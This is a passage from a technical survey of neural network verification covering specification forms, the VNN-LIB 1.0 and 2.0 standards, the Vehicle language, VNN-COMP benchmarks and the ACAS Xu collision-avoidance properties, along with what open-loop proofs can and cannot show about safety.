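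How useful a global specification is depends on whether anyone can describe the input domain. For an aircraft controller with five measurements, nearly every combination of values within sensible limits is meaningful, so it is reasonable to specify the network's behaviour for all of them. For images, most of the domain is noise, and Cordeiro and colleagues see no reason to require any particular behaviour there. The case for global specifications is therefore strongest outside image classification, and checking only small regions does the most harm when people carry the habit over to domains where they could have written a better specification.

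Fijalkow and Gupta tried to make a global statement about images by using a generative model as the description of the domain. Let $G_c$ be a model that turns a random vector $z$ into an image of class $c$, and let $C$ be the classifier. They require, for every class,

$$\Pr_{z}\big[\,\forall z':\ \|z'-z\| \le \varepsilon \Rightarrow C(G_c(z')) = c\,\big] \ge 1-\delta.$$

In other words, for nearly all random vectors, every nearby vector must also produce a correctly classified image. One can estimate the probability by drawing random vectors and running a local robustness check on each. About 10,000 checks give a precision of one percentage point. Fijalkow and Gupta considered this too slow in 2019, when one check took from dozens of seconds to a few minutes. The certified-training study mentioned above ran 60,000 checks across six networks, and only 5% timed out. Those networks were trained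 to be easy to verify and had no generator in front of them, but the number of checks alone is no longer an obstacle. The estimate's usefulness would still depend on how well the generative model represents real images.

Cordeiro and colleagues locate the problem elsewhere, in the distance between what people want from a system and what a verifier can read. They divide a full proof into three steps. Let $f$ be the network, $e$ the function that turns real-world data into a vector, $u$ the function that turns the output vector into an answer, and $s$ the program that uses the answer. The steps are

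$$\Xi(f), \qquad \forall g:\ \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e), \qquad \forall h:\ \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h)).$$

$\Xi$ is a property of the network, $\Phi$ is a property of the network together with its encoding and decoding, and $\Psi$ is the property people want the whole program to have. Verifiers normally prove only that the network satisfies $\Xi$. In the car example, $\Psi$ might be that the car stops for pedestrians, and $\Xi$ that certain test images keep their labels. Nobody has shown that this $\Xi$ implies this $\Psi$.

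Encoding inputs as numbers can itself cause problems. If a yes-or-no input becomes 0 or 1, specifications usually allow everything in between, because checking 0 and 1 as separate cases takes much more computation. The verifier may then return a counterexample at 0.97, a value that has no meaning in the application. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a better specification language would let people state the requirement in its own terms and leave the translation to a compiler. They know of one language that attempts this, Vehicle.

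A specification language can make missing steps visible and prevent translation mistakes, but people still have to decide what the requirement should be. No notation defines the data manifold of an image classifier, so the argument for such a language is more promising for networks whose inputs have names and units.

### What speaks for local robustness

Local robustness makes results easy to compare. Two research groups that use the same network, image and $\varepsilon$ are solving exactly the same problem, and neither has to trust the other's judgement about the application. This allowed König to run a single large comparison, which used about 16 CPU years and one GPU year. It showed that the leading verifiers often solve different instances, which a ranking by total score would not show.

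König also argues that the findings apply more widely, because most verification tasks can be translated into local robustness queries. The translation builds the original conditions into a modified network, so that a violation of the property becomes a change of label. This is a good argument that algorithms for proving robustness can prove many other properties too. But it does not help researchers choose a property, because they must state the original conditions before translating them.

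The networks in image benchmarks have also grown much larger. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of the 200 CIFAR100 instances, on networks with roughly 200 to 300 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. Part of this progress comes from the small input regions, which leave many ReLUs in a fixed state. Some networks are also made shallower or less accurate so that they can be verified. The two transformers in the ViT benchmark are deliberately shallow and narrow, and classify only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images correctly.

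The most practical argument for checking local robustness is that many applications need it, even if they need other things too. A sign reader is hard to call reliable if an invisible change to the image changes its answer. Wang and colleagues report that a 2022 draft of the standard ISO/IEC 25059 made robustness a part of reliability for AI systems. The draft defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", including unseen or invalid inputs and harsh conditions. A counterexample near a clear test image is therefore good evidence against a network's reliability, but a proof of robustness around that image covers only a small part of the draft's definition.

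### Image benchmarks with more realistic disturbances

Two VNN-COMP benchmarks keep the image classifier but replace the arbitrary pixel noise. Ladner and colleagues describe how the benchmarks' proposers built the input sets.

The disturbance in MetaRoom is physical, a small movement of a robot's camera indoors. Its creators used dense three-dimensional point clouds of rooms to compute the image that the camera would record at any position. They moved the camera along one axis or rotated it about another, and recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel over the movement. These limits form the box that the verifier receives, and the network must give the object the same label, out of 20, throughout the box.

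The box turns a movement described by one number into 5,376 separate pixel ranges. When a camera moves past an edge, one pixel may get brighter as its neighbour gets darker, but the box also allows both to get brighter. A proof for the box still covers the movement if the limits are correct, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces. The movements are also far smaller than a moving robot would experience, for example a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees.

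The distribution-shift benchmark, dist_shift, uses a learned disturbance. The Marabou team trained a generative model that takes a handwritten digit and a short code for the disturbance, and produces a slanted version of the digit. They joined this model to a digit classifier to form one network. Each instance fixes the original digit and lets the code vary within a small ball. Another network computes the ball's centre, which represents the average disturbance for that digit. The combined network has 792 inputs, and 784 of them are the digit's pixels, so the code apparently has eight numbers.

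Since the generator is part of the network, the verifier considers only images that the generator can produce, without unrelated noise, and any counterexample is one of them. However, the verifier must compute bounds through the generator as well as the classifier, and the proof does not cover slanted digits that the generator cannot produce. Both benchmarks improve only the precondition, since the postcondition is still the label of the original image.

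## What can a specification demand besides an unchanged label?

A benchmark can also change the postcondition, which allows far more properties than a better input region does. The table shows six forms that recur in benchmarks and in the literature. Each requirement must hold for every allowed input $x$ or, where $x'$ appears, for every allowed pair. Here $\gamma$ is a tolerance set in the specification, $r$ is a known reference function, $g$ is a second network, and $h$ is a formula for how far an answer departs from a physical law.

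| Form | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output range ("if-then") | $x \in P \Rightarrow l \le f(x) \le u$ | A cruise controller never requests an acceleration outside fixed limits |
| Bounded error | $\lvert f(x) - r(x) \rvert \le \gamma$ | A learned database index points close to the true position of a record |
| Monotonicity | $x_i \le x'_i$, other inputs equal $\Rightarrow f(x) \le f(x')$ | A wider database query never gets a lower row estimate |
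| Global robustness | $\lVert x - x' \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \Rightarrow \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert_\infty \le \gamma$ | A small sensor error never changes the output much, whatever the reading |
| Equivalence | $\lvert f(x) - g(x) \rvert \le \gamma$ | A compressed network stays close to the original |
| Physical constraint | $\lvert h(x, f(x)) \rvert \le \gamma$ | Predicted power flows at a junction of the grid balance |

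The simplest such demand is an output range, which can cover the whole input domain with a single run of the network. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from adaptive cruise control. The network receives the car's speed (0 to 50), the relative speed of the car ahead (−50 to 50) and the distance between them (0 to 150). Its output must stay within the acceleration limits of the production controller it imitates. The paper's formula puts these limits at −3 and 1, but its explanation of the formula puts them at −1 and 3. The formula is more plausible, since a car brakes harder than it speeds up, but a verifier would process either version without reporting an error.

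Authors often express a bound on error as a list of allowed output ranges. For the database index in NN4Sys, Ladner and colleagues describe pairs of intervals, where every input in the first interval must lead to an output in the second. If the reference value changes within an input interval, the output interval has to allow for the whole change, so the specification only approximates the error bound. Narrower input intervals make the approximation closer but produce more cases to verify.

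Two networks can be equivalent in their numerical outputs, which Cordeiro and colleagues call ε-equivalence, or only in how they rank the classes, which they call top-k equivalence. Both are useful after an engineer retrains a network or stores its weights with fewer digits, because the old network serves as the reference and nobody has to describe correct behaviour separately. However, if the old network was wrong, an equivalent new one will be wrong too.

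Monotonicity and global robustness compare two runs of the same network, so a counterexample is a pair of inputs, and neither output needs to look wrong by itself. Such relations are easy to misstate. Boetius and Leue define global monotonicity over all pairs of inputs in which one chosen component rises or stays the same, but their formula does not require the other components to stay equal. If two inputs agree in the chosen component and differ elsewhere, the formula applies in both directions, so their outputs must be identical. Only a network that ignores every component except the chosen one can satisfy this.

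### Versions of global robustness

Researchers have found several ways to avoid the problem that strict global robustness forces one label on every input.

The version in the table limits how far the scores may move but allows the label to change. However, if an input's highest score exceeds the next by more than $2\gamma$, changing the input by up to $\varepsilon$ cannot alter the label, because each score moves by at most $\gamma$. One proof for the whole domain therefore replaces separate robustness proofs for all inputs with such a margin, and running the network once on an input shows whether it has one.

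Lipschitz continuity is a related requirement in which the permitted output change grows with the distance between the inputs:

$$\lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert_\infty \le K\, \lVert x - x' \rVert_\infty.$$

A network that is Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$ is also globally robust with $\gamma = K\varepsilon$ for every $\varepsilon$. Boetius and Leue note that many architectures are always Lipschitz continuous for some $K$, so the useful question is whether $K$ is small enough.

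They also describe a version with an additional class that means "not robust here". Any two nearby inputs must receive the same ordinary label, or at least one must receive the additional label. The network can then flag noise images and border cases. A network that flags everything would also satisfy the property, so a proof has little value unless someone also measures how often the network flags real data.

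Cordeiro and colleagues mention a confidence-based version, in which the label may change near the border between classes but must stay the same if the network was confident in it. Classifiers usually compute confidence with exponentials, which adds another non-linear function to the verification problem.

### Turning two runs into one

Many verifiers accept only one network and a box of inputs, so a comparison of two runs has to become a single run of a larger network. For monotonicity in one input, the larger network receives $x$ and an increase $\delta$. It passes $x$ to one copy of the original network and $x + \delta$ to another, then subtracts:

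$$F(x, \delta) = f(x + \delta) - f(x).$$

The precondition includes $\delta \ge 0$ and the postcondition is $F(x, \delta) \ge 0$. Any counterexample $(x, \delta)$ gives the two inputs that violate monotonicity.

Consider a small network with one input:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1), \qquad 0 \le x \le 2, \quad 0 \le \delta \le 1.$$

The network's output rises with slope 1 until $x = 1$ and with slope 0.5 after that. The property is therefore true, and the smallest value of $F$ is 0. How close a verifier gets to 0 depends on the information it keeps about the two copies.

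| Information the verifier keeps | Lower limit on F |
|---|---|
| A separate interval for each ReLU | −3 |
| The exact output range of each copy | −1.5 |
| Linear bounds in x and δ | −1/3 |
| Linear bounds, after splitting on ReLU states | 0 |

The exact range of $f(x + \delta)$ is 0 to 2 and the exact range of $f(x)$ is 0 to 1.5. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a lower limit of $0 - 1.5 = -1.5$. Reaching this value would require $x$ to be 0 in one copy and 2 in the other. Knowing the exact range of each copy is therefore not enough, and a verifier must also track how the copies depend on each other.

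Splitting the input ranges does not solve the problem. On any piece where $x$ runs from $a$ to $b$ and $\delta$ starts at 0, the range of $f(x + \delta)$ starts at $f(a)$ and the range of $f(x)$ ends at $f(b)$. The lower limit on their difference is therefore $f(a) - f(b)$, which is negative no matter how narrow the piece is. A verifier that only compares output ranges would keep splitting near $\delta = 0$ forever.

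Linear bounds do better because they keep $x$ and $\delta$ as symbols. Neither $x$ nor $x + \delta$ is ever negative, so the first ReLU in each copy just passes its input on. Most of $x$ then cancels:

$$F(x, \delta) = \delta - 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x + \delta - 1) + 0.5\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1).$$

On the allowed inputs, $\text{ReLU}(x + \delta - 1)$ is at most $\tfrac{2}{3}(x + \delta)$, and $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ is at least $\tfrac{2}{3}(x - 1)$. Substituting these lines gives $F \ge \tfrac{2}{3}\delta - \tfrac{1}{3}$, and hence the limit of −1/3. To close the remaining gap, the verifier splits on the states of the two ReLUs:

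$$F(x, \delta) = \begin{cases} \delta & \text{if } x + \delta \le 1, \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - x) & \text{if } x \le 1 \le x + \delta, \\ \tfrac{1}{2}\delta & \text{if } x \ge 1. \end{cases}$$

None of these expressions can be negative, so the verdict is unsat.

Boetius and Leue generalise the construction by adding a small hand-built network on each side of the network being verified. The first turns a box of numbers into the inputs that need comparing, and the second gives a non-negative output exactly when the relation holds. Both can consist of ordinary layers because $\max(a, b) = \text{ReLU}(a - b) + b$. Conditions can be joined with "and" by taking a minimum or with "or" by taking a maximum. The first network can also keep inputs inside the domain. In the worked example, $x + \delta$ reaches 3, and if the domain ended at 2, the first network could cap it at 2.

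The larger network is harder to verify. Two copies of an ACAS Xu network have 600 ReLUs instead of 300, which squares the number of possible combinations of ReLU states. Monotonicity in a single measurement raises the number of inputs from five to six, while global robustness raises it to ten. Boetius and Leue accept that some properties still need specialised methods. They cite the Interleaving Twin Encoding, which links each neuron to its counterpart in the other copy.

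### What VNN-LIB 1.0 could not express

The first version of VNN-LIB assumed a single network with one input tensor and one output tensor (a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions). It could not refer to values inside the network. It also had no number types, so a specification left open whether the proof should cover exact real numbers or the rounded numbers a computer uses. Roy and colleagues add that it never had a formal grammar, and that tools came to accept incompatible variants.

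In their 2023 description, Demarchi and colleagues allow authors to number the entries of a matrix consecutively, but their text and formula give different orders. The text specifies row-major order (one row after another), while the formula numbers the entries one column after another. In a matrix with two rows and three columns, counting from 0, the second entry of the first row is number 1 according to the text and number 2 according to the formula. A tool that followed the text would verify a different property from one that followed the formula.

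It is unclear what arithmetic VNN-LIB 1.0 allowed. Ladner and colleagues write that it could not express linear arithmetic constraints, whereas Roy and colleagues write that version 2.0 has the same arithmetic operations as its predecessor. Both accounts may be right. VNN-LIB borrowed its notation from SMT-LIB, an established language for logic solvers that includes arithmetic, but the tools may have supported only part of it.

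Benchmarks such as LinearizeNN worked around the limits by building part of the specification into the network as extra layers, as in the construction of $F$ above. CAISAR, a verification platform with its own specification language, automated this approach in version 2.0. For certain patterns, it generates a single ONNX file that combines several networks with parts of the specification.

The workaround has several drawbacks. It can introduce operations that the original network never used. The power-grid benchmark ml4acopf, for example, adds sines, cosines and squares to a network of matrix multiplications and ReLUs. Roy and colleagues object that merging also hides that two parts of a file are copies of the same network, so a verifier cannot reuse bounds from one copy in the other. The merged file is also not the one that will run in the finished product.

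People also have to trust the encoding. If someone subtracts the two copies in the wrong order, the verifier will correctly prove a statement about the wrong function. An author can catch many such mistakes by running the merged and original networks on random inputs and comparing the results. This test does not reveal a mistake in the intended relation, such as the missing condition in the definition of monotonicity above.

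### VNN-LIB 2.0

Version 2.0 of the VNN-LIB standard came out on 14 December 2025. *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) lists a formal grammar, number types, and support for several networks, several inputs and outputs, and hidden layers. The release also included ready-made parsers, which ran 2 to 1,000 times as fast as the parsers in some existing verifiers.

In the new version, the monotonicity example needs no merged network. After a line with the version number, the file could read:

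```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [1])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 2.0))
(assert (>= U[0] X[0]))
(assert (<= U[0] (+ X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (< V[0] Y[0]))
```

The first declaration introduces the network with input `X` and output `Y`, each a single number. The second introduces another run of the same network, with input `U` and output `V`. The four assertions that follow are the precondition, where `U` stands for $x + \delta$. The last line is the postcondition, which authors still have to negate by hand.

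The line `equal-to` requires both declarations to refer to the same model file. A related line, `isomorphic-to`, is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect `equal-to` and `isomorphic-to` to make verification much more efficient by letting a verifier transfer bounds between the copies, but the researchers give no measurements.

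Many verifiers calculate as though a network used exact real numbers, although a running network rounds every result. A specification that uses a type such as `float32` requires a proof about rounded arithmetic. The type `real` is a compromise by which the specification's author explicitly permits the verifier to ignore rounding and accepts that the result may not hold for the running program. The type rules also forbid mixing number formats within an expression.

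Authors can multiply variables as well as add and subtract them, so they can require, for example, that a car's distance $d$ to the vehicle ahead be at least its braking distance at speed $v$ and deceleration $a$. The grammar has no division, so they can't write the usual formula $d \ge v^2 / 2a$, but they can write $2ad \ge v^2$, which is equivalent for positive $a$. The grammar also has no sines or cosines, so authors will still have to encode some constraints from physics in the network.

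VNN-LIB's designers could not complete its formal semantics by themselves, because the meaning of a specification depends on what the network computes, and ONNX describes some of its operations only loosely. Cordeiro and colleagues quote its one-sentence, non-mathematical description of convolution, a standard image-processing layer. Roy and colleagues therefore define VNN-LIB relative to an abstract list of things that a network format must supply, such as its number types and the function that each model computes. They used Agda, a program for writing machine-checked proofs, to check that these definitions are consistent. The definitions are precise once somebody fills in the list for ONNX, but a working group set up in 2024 to give part of ONNX an exact meaning had announced no release date by 2026.

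In the 2026 competition, all 24 regular benchmarks came in both version 1.0 and version 2.0. The tools could read most of the version 2.0 files, and they fell back on the version 1.0 file when the new one contained a construct they didn't support. In that sense, Ladner and colleagues are right to call adoption of the new version wide. But benchmarks that also exist in version 1.0 hardly need the new features, and the four that exist only in version 2.0 make up just 200 of the 3,618 instances, or 5.5%.

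The results for those four are harder to interpret because they share the extended track with two older benchmarks. Six of the 13 tools scored points in that track. α,β-CROWN received the maximum of 600 points, so no other tool did better on any of the six benchmarks. PyRAT's 478 points must come from at least five benchmarks, including at least three of the four new ones. At least two verifiers can therefore handle most of the new kinds of specification, but it is too early to say that the field has adopted them. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 in 2027.

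### Languages closer to the application

Several languages compile a higher-level requirement into the verifier's input. They usually include a "for all" operator, so people can write the property itself instead of the search for a counterexample. Cordeiro and colleagues say that the language of DNNV, a framework that passes properties to different verifiers, lacks such quantifiers, but DNNV's documentation includes a local robustness property written with an explicit `Forall`.

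Vehicle goes furthest towards the units of the application. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, demonstrate it on a car that must stay on a straight road 6 metres wide in a changing crosswind. The network receives the current sensor reading $s$ and the previous one $s'$, both in metres from the centre of the road, and returns a change of sideways velocity $c(s, s')$. The specification is

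$$|s| \le 3.25 \text{ and } |s'| \le 3.25 \;\Rightarrow\; |c(s, s') + 2s - s'| < 1.25.$$

The term $2s - s'$ is the position the car would reach next if it kept drifting at the same rate. The limit of 1.25 metres follows from half the width of the road, which is 3 metres. A change in the wind can add 1 metre. Each sensor reading can be wrong by 0.25 metres, and the term uses the current reading twice and the previous one once, so the sensor can add up to 0.75 metres of error. This leaves $3 - 1 - 0.75 = 1.25$.

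The network itself does not work in metres, since its inputs are scaled from the range −4 to 4 onto 0 to 1. Vehicle's compiler converts the specification into two queries for the Marabou verifier, one for each side of the absolute value. Both limit the scaled inputs $x_0$ and $x_1$ to between 0.09375 and 0.90625, and one of them asks whether

$$16x_0 - 8x_1 + y_0 \le 2.75$$

is possible. Substituting $s = 8x_0 - 4$ and $s' = 8x_1 - 4$ into the original condition confirms the translation. An expert on cars could check the version in metres, but would hardly recognise an error in the 2.75.

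The same specification also compiles into a statement in Agda and into a loss function that pushes the network towards satisfying the property during training. The loss function is useful because networks often fail to learn such properties from data alone. Without a shared specification, somebody has to write the requirement separately for each tool and judge informally whether the versions agree.

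These languages have their own limits. Vehicle's compiler, as Daggitt and colleagues describe it, replaces metres with network inputs using elimination techniques for linear equations and inequalities, so it suits simple scaling better than a complicated encoding of text or images. According to its documentation, Vehicle accepts only networks with one input node and one output node. Cordeiro and colleagues note that it connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR.

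### What remains hard to express

None of these languages has a formula for "there is a pedestrian in the image", and a VNN-LIB file cannot express a probability either. It can express the question of whether a violation exists, but not whether violations make up less than one in a million of the inputs that occur in use. That would require a distribution over the inputs and a way to weigh the violations. Some verifiers can already give answers of this kind, such as Vanderbilt University's NNV, which has a statistical method for large networks that provides only probabilistic guarantees. However, the specification has no place to state an acceptable probability.

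VNN-LIB also cannot express requirements that combine "for every" with "there is", such as the requirement that every rejected loan applicant could win approval through some change they could realistically make. A counterexample would be an applicant for whom all such changes fail, but a VNN-LIB query can only test whether one set of values exists that meets its constraints. Requirements on a network's gradient, including the stability of explanations based on saliency maps, cannot be expressed because the language has no way to refer to derivatives. Roy and colleagues report that they have received a proposal to add them.

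A specification can express some claims about time. An author could declare one copy of a controller for each control step and use assertions to connect each output to the next input, provided that additions and multiplications are enough to describe the motion. Fifty steps would need fifty copies, and the proof would cover only those steps. Specifications have no direct way to express differential equations or the word "always". In the car example, Daggitt and colleagues proved in Agda, by induction over the sequence of wind changes and sensor errors, that the car never leaves the road. The verifier only had to establish the condition for a single step. Lyapunov functions and safety certificates also reduce a claim about all future times to conditions on single states or steps.

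## What can be proved about a control network on its own?

A controller runs many times while the system it steers is moving, but an open-loop specification covers a single run. It states a condition that the output must meet for a given set of measurements. When the controller has only a few inputs, a proof can cover large parts of its operating range. The proof does not cover what happens after the output takes effect. ACAS Xu illustrates both points.

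### What the ACAS Xu networks do

Large commercial aircraft must carry TCAS, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision. Its intended successor, ACAS X, bases its warnings on an optimisation that weighs the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft and advises horizontal turns. Katz and colleagues explain that its developers first stored the advisories in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available on certified aircraft hardware. The 45 networks can replace this table and need less than 3 megabytes.

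Seven quantities determine an advisory. Two of them take only a few fixed values: the previous advisory, and the time $\tau$ until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. The developers trained one network for each combination. Since there are five possible previous advisories, 45 networks implies nine values of $\tau$. The other five quantities are the inputs of every network:

- the distance $\rho$ to the intruder
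- the angle $\theta$ at which the intruder appears, relative to the aircraft's own heading
- the intruder's heading $\psi$, relative to the aircraft's own
- the speeds $v_{\text{own}}$ and $v_{\text{int}}$ of the two aircraft

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The advisory is the option with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3. Each network has 300 ReLUs, in six layers of 50, and 13,305 weights and biases.

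Developers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues consider this insufficient for a network with continuous inputs.

### The ten properties

The properties are meant to ensure that the system does not advise unnecessary turns, gives consistent advice within a region, and does not advise strong turns when $\tau$ is large. The table gives the 2017 results, with the average time Reluplex took on the instances it settled.

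| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | 41 hold, 4 timeouts | 2.7 hours |
| 2 | Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 holds, 35 fail | 38 minutes |
| 3 and 4 | Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All hold | 11 and 5 minutes |
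| 5 | Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Holds | 5.4 hours |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timeout | – |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Fails | 11 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10 | Consistent advice in one region | 1 each | All hold | 5.5 to 50 hours |

Let $y$ with a subscript stand for the score of an advisory, with C for "clear of conflict", W and S for weak and strong, and L and R for left and right. Three of the postconditions are then

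$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Property 1:}\quad & y_{C} < 1500,\\
\text{Property 3:}\quad & y_{C} > \min(y_{WL}, y_{WR}, y_{SL}, y_{SR}),\\
\text{Property 8:}\quad & \min(y_{C}, y_{WL}) < \min(y_{WR}, y_{SL}, y_{SR}).
\end{aligned}
$$

The most useful result came from Property 8, for which Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the lookup table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

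Property 1 limits the score of "clear of conflict" but does not require the system to choose it, so it is weaker than it looks. In 2017, at least $41 + 35 - 45 = 31$ networks satisfied property 1 and violated property 2. Their "clear of conflict" score provably stays below the limit but can still be the worst of the five under similar conditions.

### From ten days to a few seconds

General-purpose solvers could hardly handle these networks in 2017. Katz and colleagues tested five such solvers and Reluplex on eight simple queries about whether one output of a network could reach a certain value, using two of the networks. With a limit of four hours per query, two of the general-purpose solvers answered none, and the best, Gurobi, answered three. Reluplex answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. It split on a ReLU only after repeated attempts to repair its value had failed, and once it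 had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined whether the rest were active or inactive.

Reluplex settled 166 of 171 instances of the ten properties in about ten days total. It calculated with rounded numbers, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds per instance. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each settled all 186 instances, 139 as unsat and 47 as sat. Nine of the 13 tools settled at least 95%, and SuperSimple, which never splits, settled about half. The published run times appear to list the instances property by property. If so, property 1 holds on all 45 networks, including the four on which Reluplex had failed to prove it, and PyRAT proved it in under three seconds on each.

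Part of the gain comes from hardware, since most of the 2026 tools used a graphics processor. But nnenum settled 98% of the instances without one (and gave one wrong answer), so much of the gain must come from better algorithms.

The competition applies properties 1 to 4 to all 45 networks, whereas the original study left some out. For property 3, three of the 45 instances are sat. Because Reluplex had proved the property on 42 networks, these three must be the ones that the original study excluded. They are seventh, eighth and ninth in the list, which probably makes them the networks with the largest $\tau$ after a "clear of conflict" advisory. An aircraft does not need to turn to avoid an intruder that is straight ahead but far above or below, so these counterexamples probably result from applying the property too widely.

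The same order of instances suggests that property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, has a counterexample. Of the 47 counterexamples, 39 are for property 2, three each are for properties 3 and 4, and one is for property 8, which leaves one. Reluplex had proved properties 5, 6, 9 and 10, so the remaining counterexample must be for property 7, meaning that at some input the network advises a strong turn despite a large vertical separation.

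### The two relational variants of 2026

Two of the new benchmarks without a published description, monotonic_acasxu and isomorphic_acasxu, apply relational properties to ACAS Xu. Each has 50 instances with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Their names and results give some hints about what the properties are.

The isomorphic variant is probably named after `isomorphic-to` in VNN-LIB 2.0, which is for networks that differ only in their weights. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 instances, 46 as unsat and four as sat. PyRAT settled 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. In 2017, Katz and colleagues tried a related problem, global robustness with two copies of a network, and succeeded only on small networks. The comparison is encouraging, but it is loose because the new instances may cover much smaller input regions.

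All 50 instances of the monotonic variant are sat, so each has a counterexample. Four tools found all 50, and CORA found 47. Whether these counterexamples show a problem with the networks depends on which input the specifications increase and how far they allow an output to move in the wrong direction.

Distance is a reasonable choice of input. If both aircraft keep flying straight, doubling the distance at the same angles and speeds doubles both the time until they are closest and the gap between them at that moment. A greater distance should therefore never make "clear of conflict" look worse. The intruder's speed is a poor choice, because an intruder crossing from the right may hit the aircraft at one speed and pass safely in front of it at a higher one.

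Even for distance, strict monotonicity is too much to ask of a network that approximates a table. Suppose that the ideal score $r$ of "clear of conflict" never rises with distance, and that the network's score $f$ differs from it by at most $e$. If $x'$ is the same situation as $x$ with a greater distance, then

$$f(x') \le r(x') + e \le r(x) + e \le f(x) + 2e.$$

The network can thus violate monotonicity by up to $2e$ even if its error is at most $e$ everywhere. A specification without a tolerance treats every such violation as a failure, which may be why all 50 instances fail. A tolerance of $2e$ would leave only counterexamples that involve an error larger than the accepted approximation error $e$.

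### Replacing a camera with a generative model

ACAS Xu receives distances and speeds, but a camera-based controller receives thousands of pixels. Placing a generative model in front of the controller $f$ allows the precondition to be a range for each of a few named quantities, as with ACAS Xu. The model $g$ generates an image from a physical state $s$ and a few latent variables $z$ that represent the surroundings, and the verifier checks the combined network $f(g(s, z))$ over ranges of $s$ and $z$.

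LinearizeNN does this for an aircraft that taxis at a steady speed. The state is the aircraft's sideways distance $p$ from the centre line and its heading error $\theta$. Two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8 represent changes in the environment.

The benchmark's proposers had approximated this controller with a set of linear models, each valid in one region of the inputs, because linear models are easier to analyse. They wanted to know whether the approximation error stays within their limits. For each region, the specification is

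$$A x + b + U_{\text{lb}} \;\le\; f(g(x)) \;\le\; A x + b + U_{\text{ub}},$$

where $x$ contains the four inputs, $Ax + b$ is the linear model, and $U_{\text{lb}}$ and $U_{\text{ub}}$ are the permitted errors. As an invented example, let the linear model be $-0.7p - 0.4\theta$ with a permitted error of 0.5 either way. At 2 metres from the centre line and a heading error of 5 degrees, the model gives −3.4, and the command must lie between −3.9 and −2.9 whatever the values of the latent variables.

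Nine tools settled all 60 instances, 59 as unsat and one as sat. The 59 proofs show that the controller behaves like its linear models in those regions. They don't show that it steers well, since a linear model that leads off the taxiway could pass the same check. They do allow a later analysis to use the simpler linear models with a guaranteed margin of error.

The cGAN benchmark contains only the image generator and a discriminator, with no controller. The discriminator estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead and scores how real the image looks. The images measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels. Each specification lets the five inputs, including the requested distance, vary within small ranges. It requires the estimated distance to stay within a slightly wider range than the requested distance, with the same centre. For example, if the requested distance is between 9.9 and 10.1 metres,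 the estimate might have to lie between 9.8 and 10.2.

The best two tools settled 20 of the 21 instances, proving the specification for eight (unsat) and finding counterexamples for 12 (sat). A counterexample does not show which network is at fault. The generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance, or the discriminator may have misread a correct image. A proof can also hide errors that cancel out. If the generator draws a vehicle at 12 metres when asked for 10, and the discriminator reads that image as 10, the specification still holds. The proof therefore shows only that the two networks are consistent with each other. Checking whether their distances are accurate requires real images with measured distances.

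A proof covers only the images that the generator can produce, as with the slanted digits of the distribution-shift benchmark. If the generator has four or five inputs, its images form a surface of at most four or five dimensions within an image space that has thousands. A little independent noise in each pixel is normally enough to move a real photograph off that surface, and rain on the lens or an unfamiliar vehicle may move it much further away.

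A margin around the proven range can cover small differences between real and generated images. Suppose every real image in a given state differs by at most $\eta$ per pixel from some image that the generator produces for the same state, and that the controller is Lipschitz continuous with constant $K$. The command for the real image then lies within $K\eta$ of the proven range. With $\eta = 0.05$ and $K = 20$, the command can fall at most 1 unit outside that range, which may be too far. In practice, $\eta$ is an estimate. Developers can search for the closest generated image to each photograph in a held-out set and publish the distances, but the guarantee for real images is no stronger than this test.

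### What an open-loop proof says about safety

An open-loop proof holds every time the controller runs on inputs in the stated set. It needs no model of the aircraft, the wind or the intruder's behaviour, so it stays valid when any of these changes. Trying to prove a property can also expose a fault, as it did with property 8. Whether following the advisories prevents collisions matters most to passengers, but Katz and colleagues left that question to future work.

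An invented case shows why the answer does not follow from properties of single advisories. Two aircraft 16,000 feet apart fly towards each other at 800 feet per second each and will meet in about ten seconds. The specification requires the system to advise a turn whenever an intruder is this close and straight ahead. Suppose the system updates its advice every second, and the network used after "strong left" advises strong right, while the one used after "strong right" advises strong left. Both networks meet the specification at every step, although the advice reverses every second.

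The aircraft's heading swings from 0 to 3 degrees and back, and averages 1.5 degrees. After ten seconds it has moved sideways by about

$$800 \times 10 \times \sin(1.5^\circ) \approx 210 \text{ feet},$$

roughly the wingspan of a large airliner. A steady strong turn in one direction would have moved it by about 2,050 feet.

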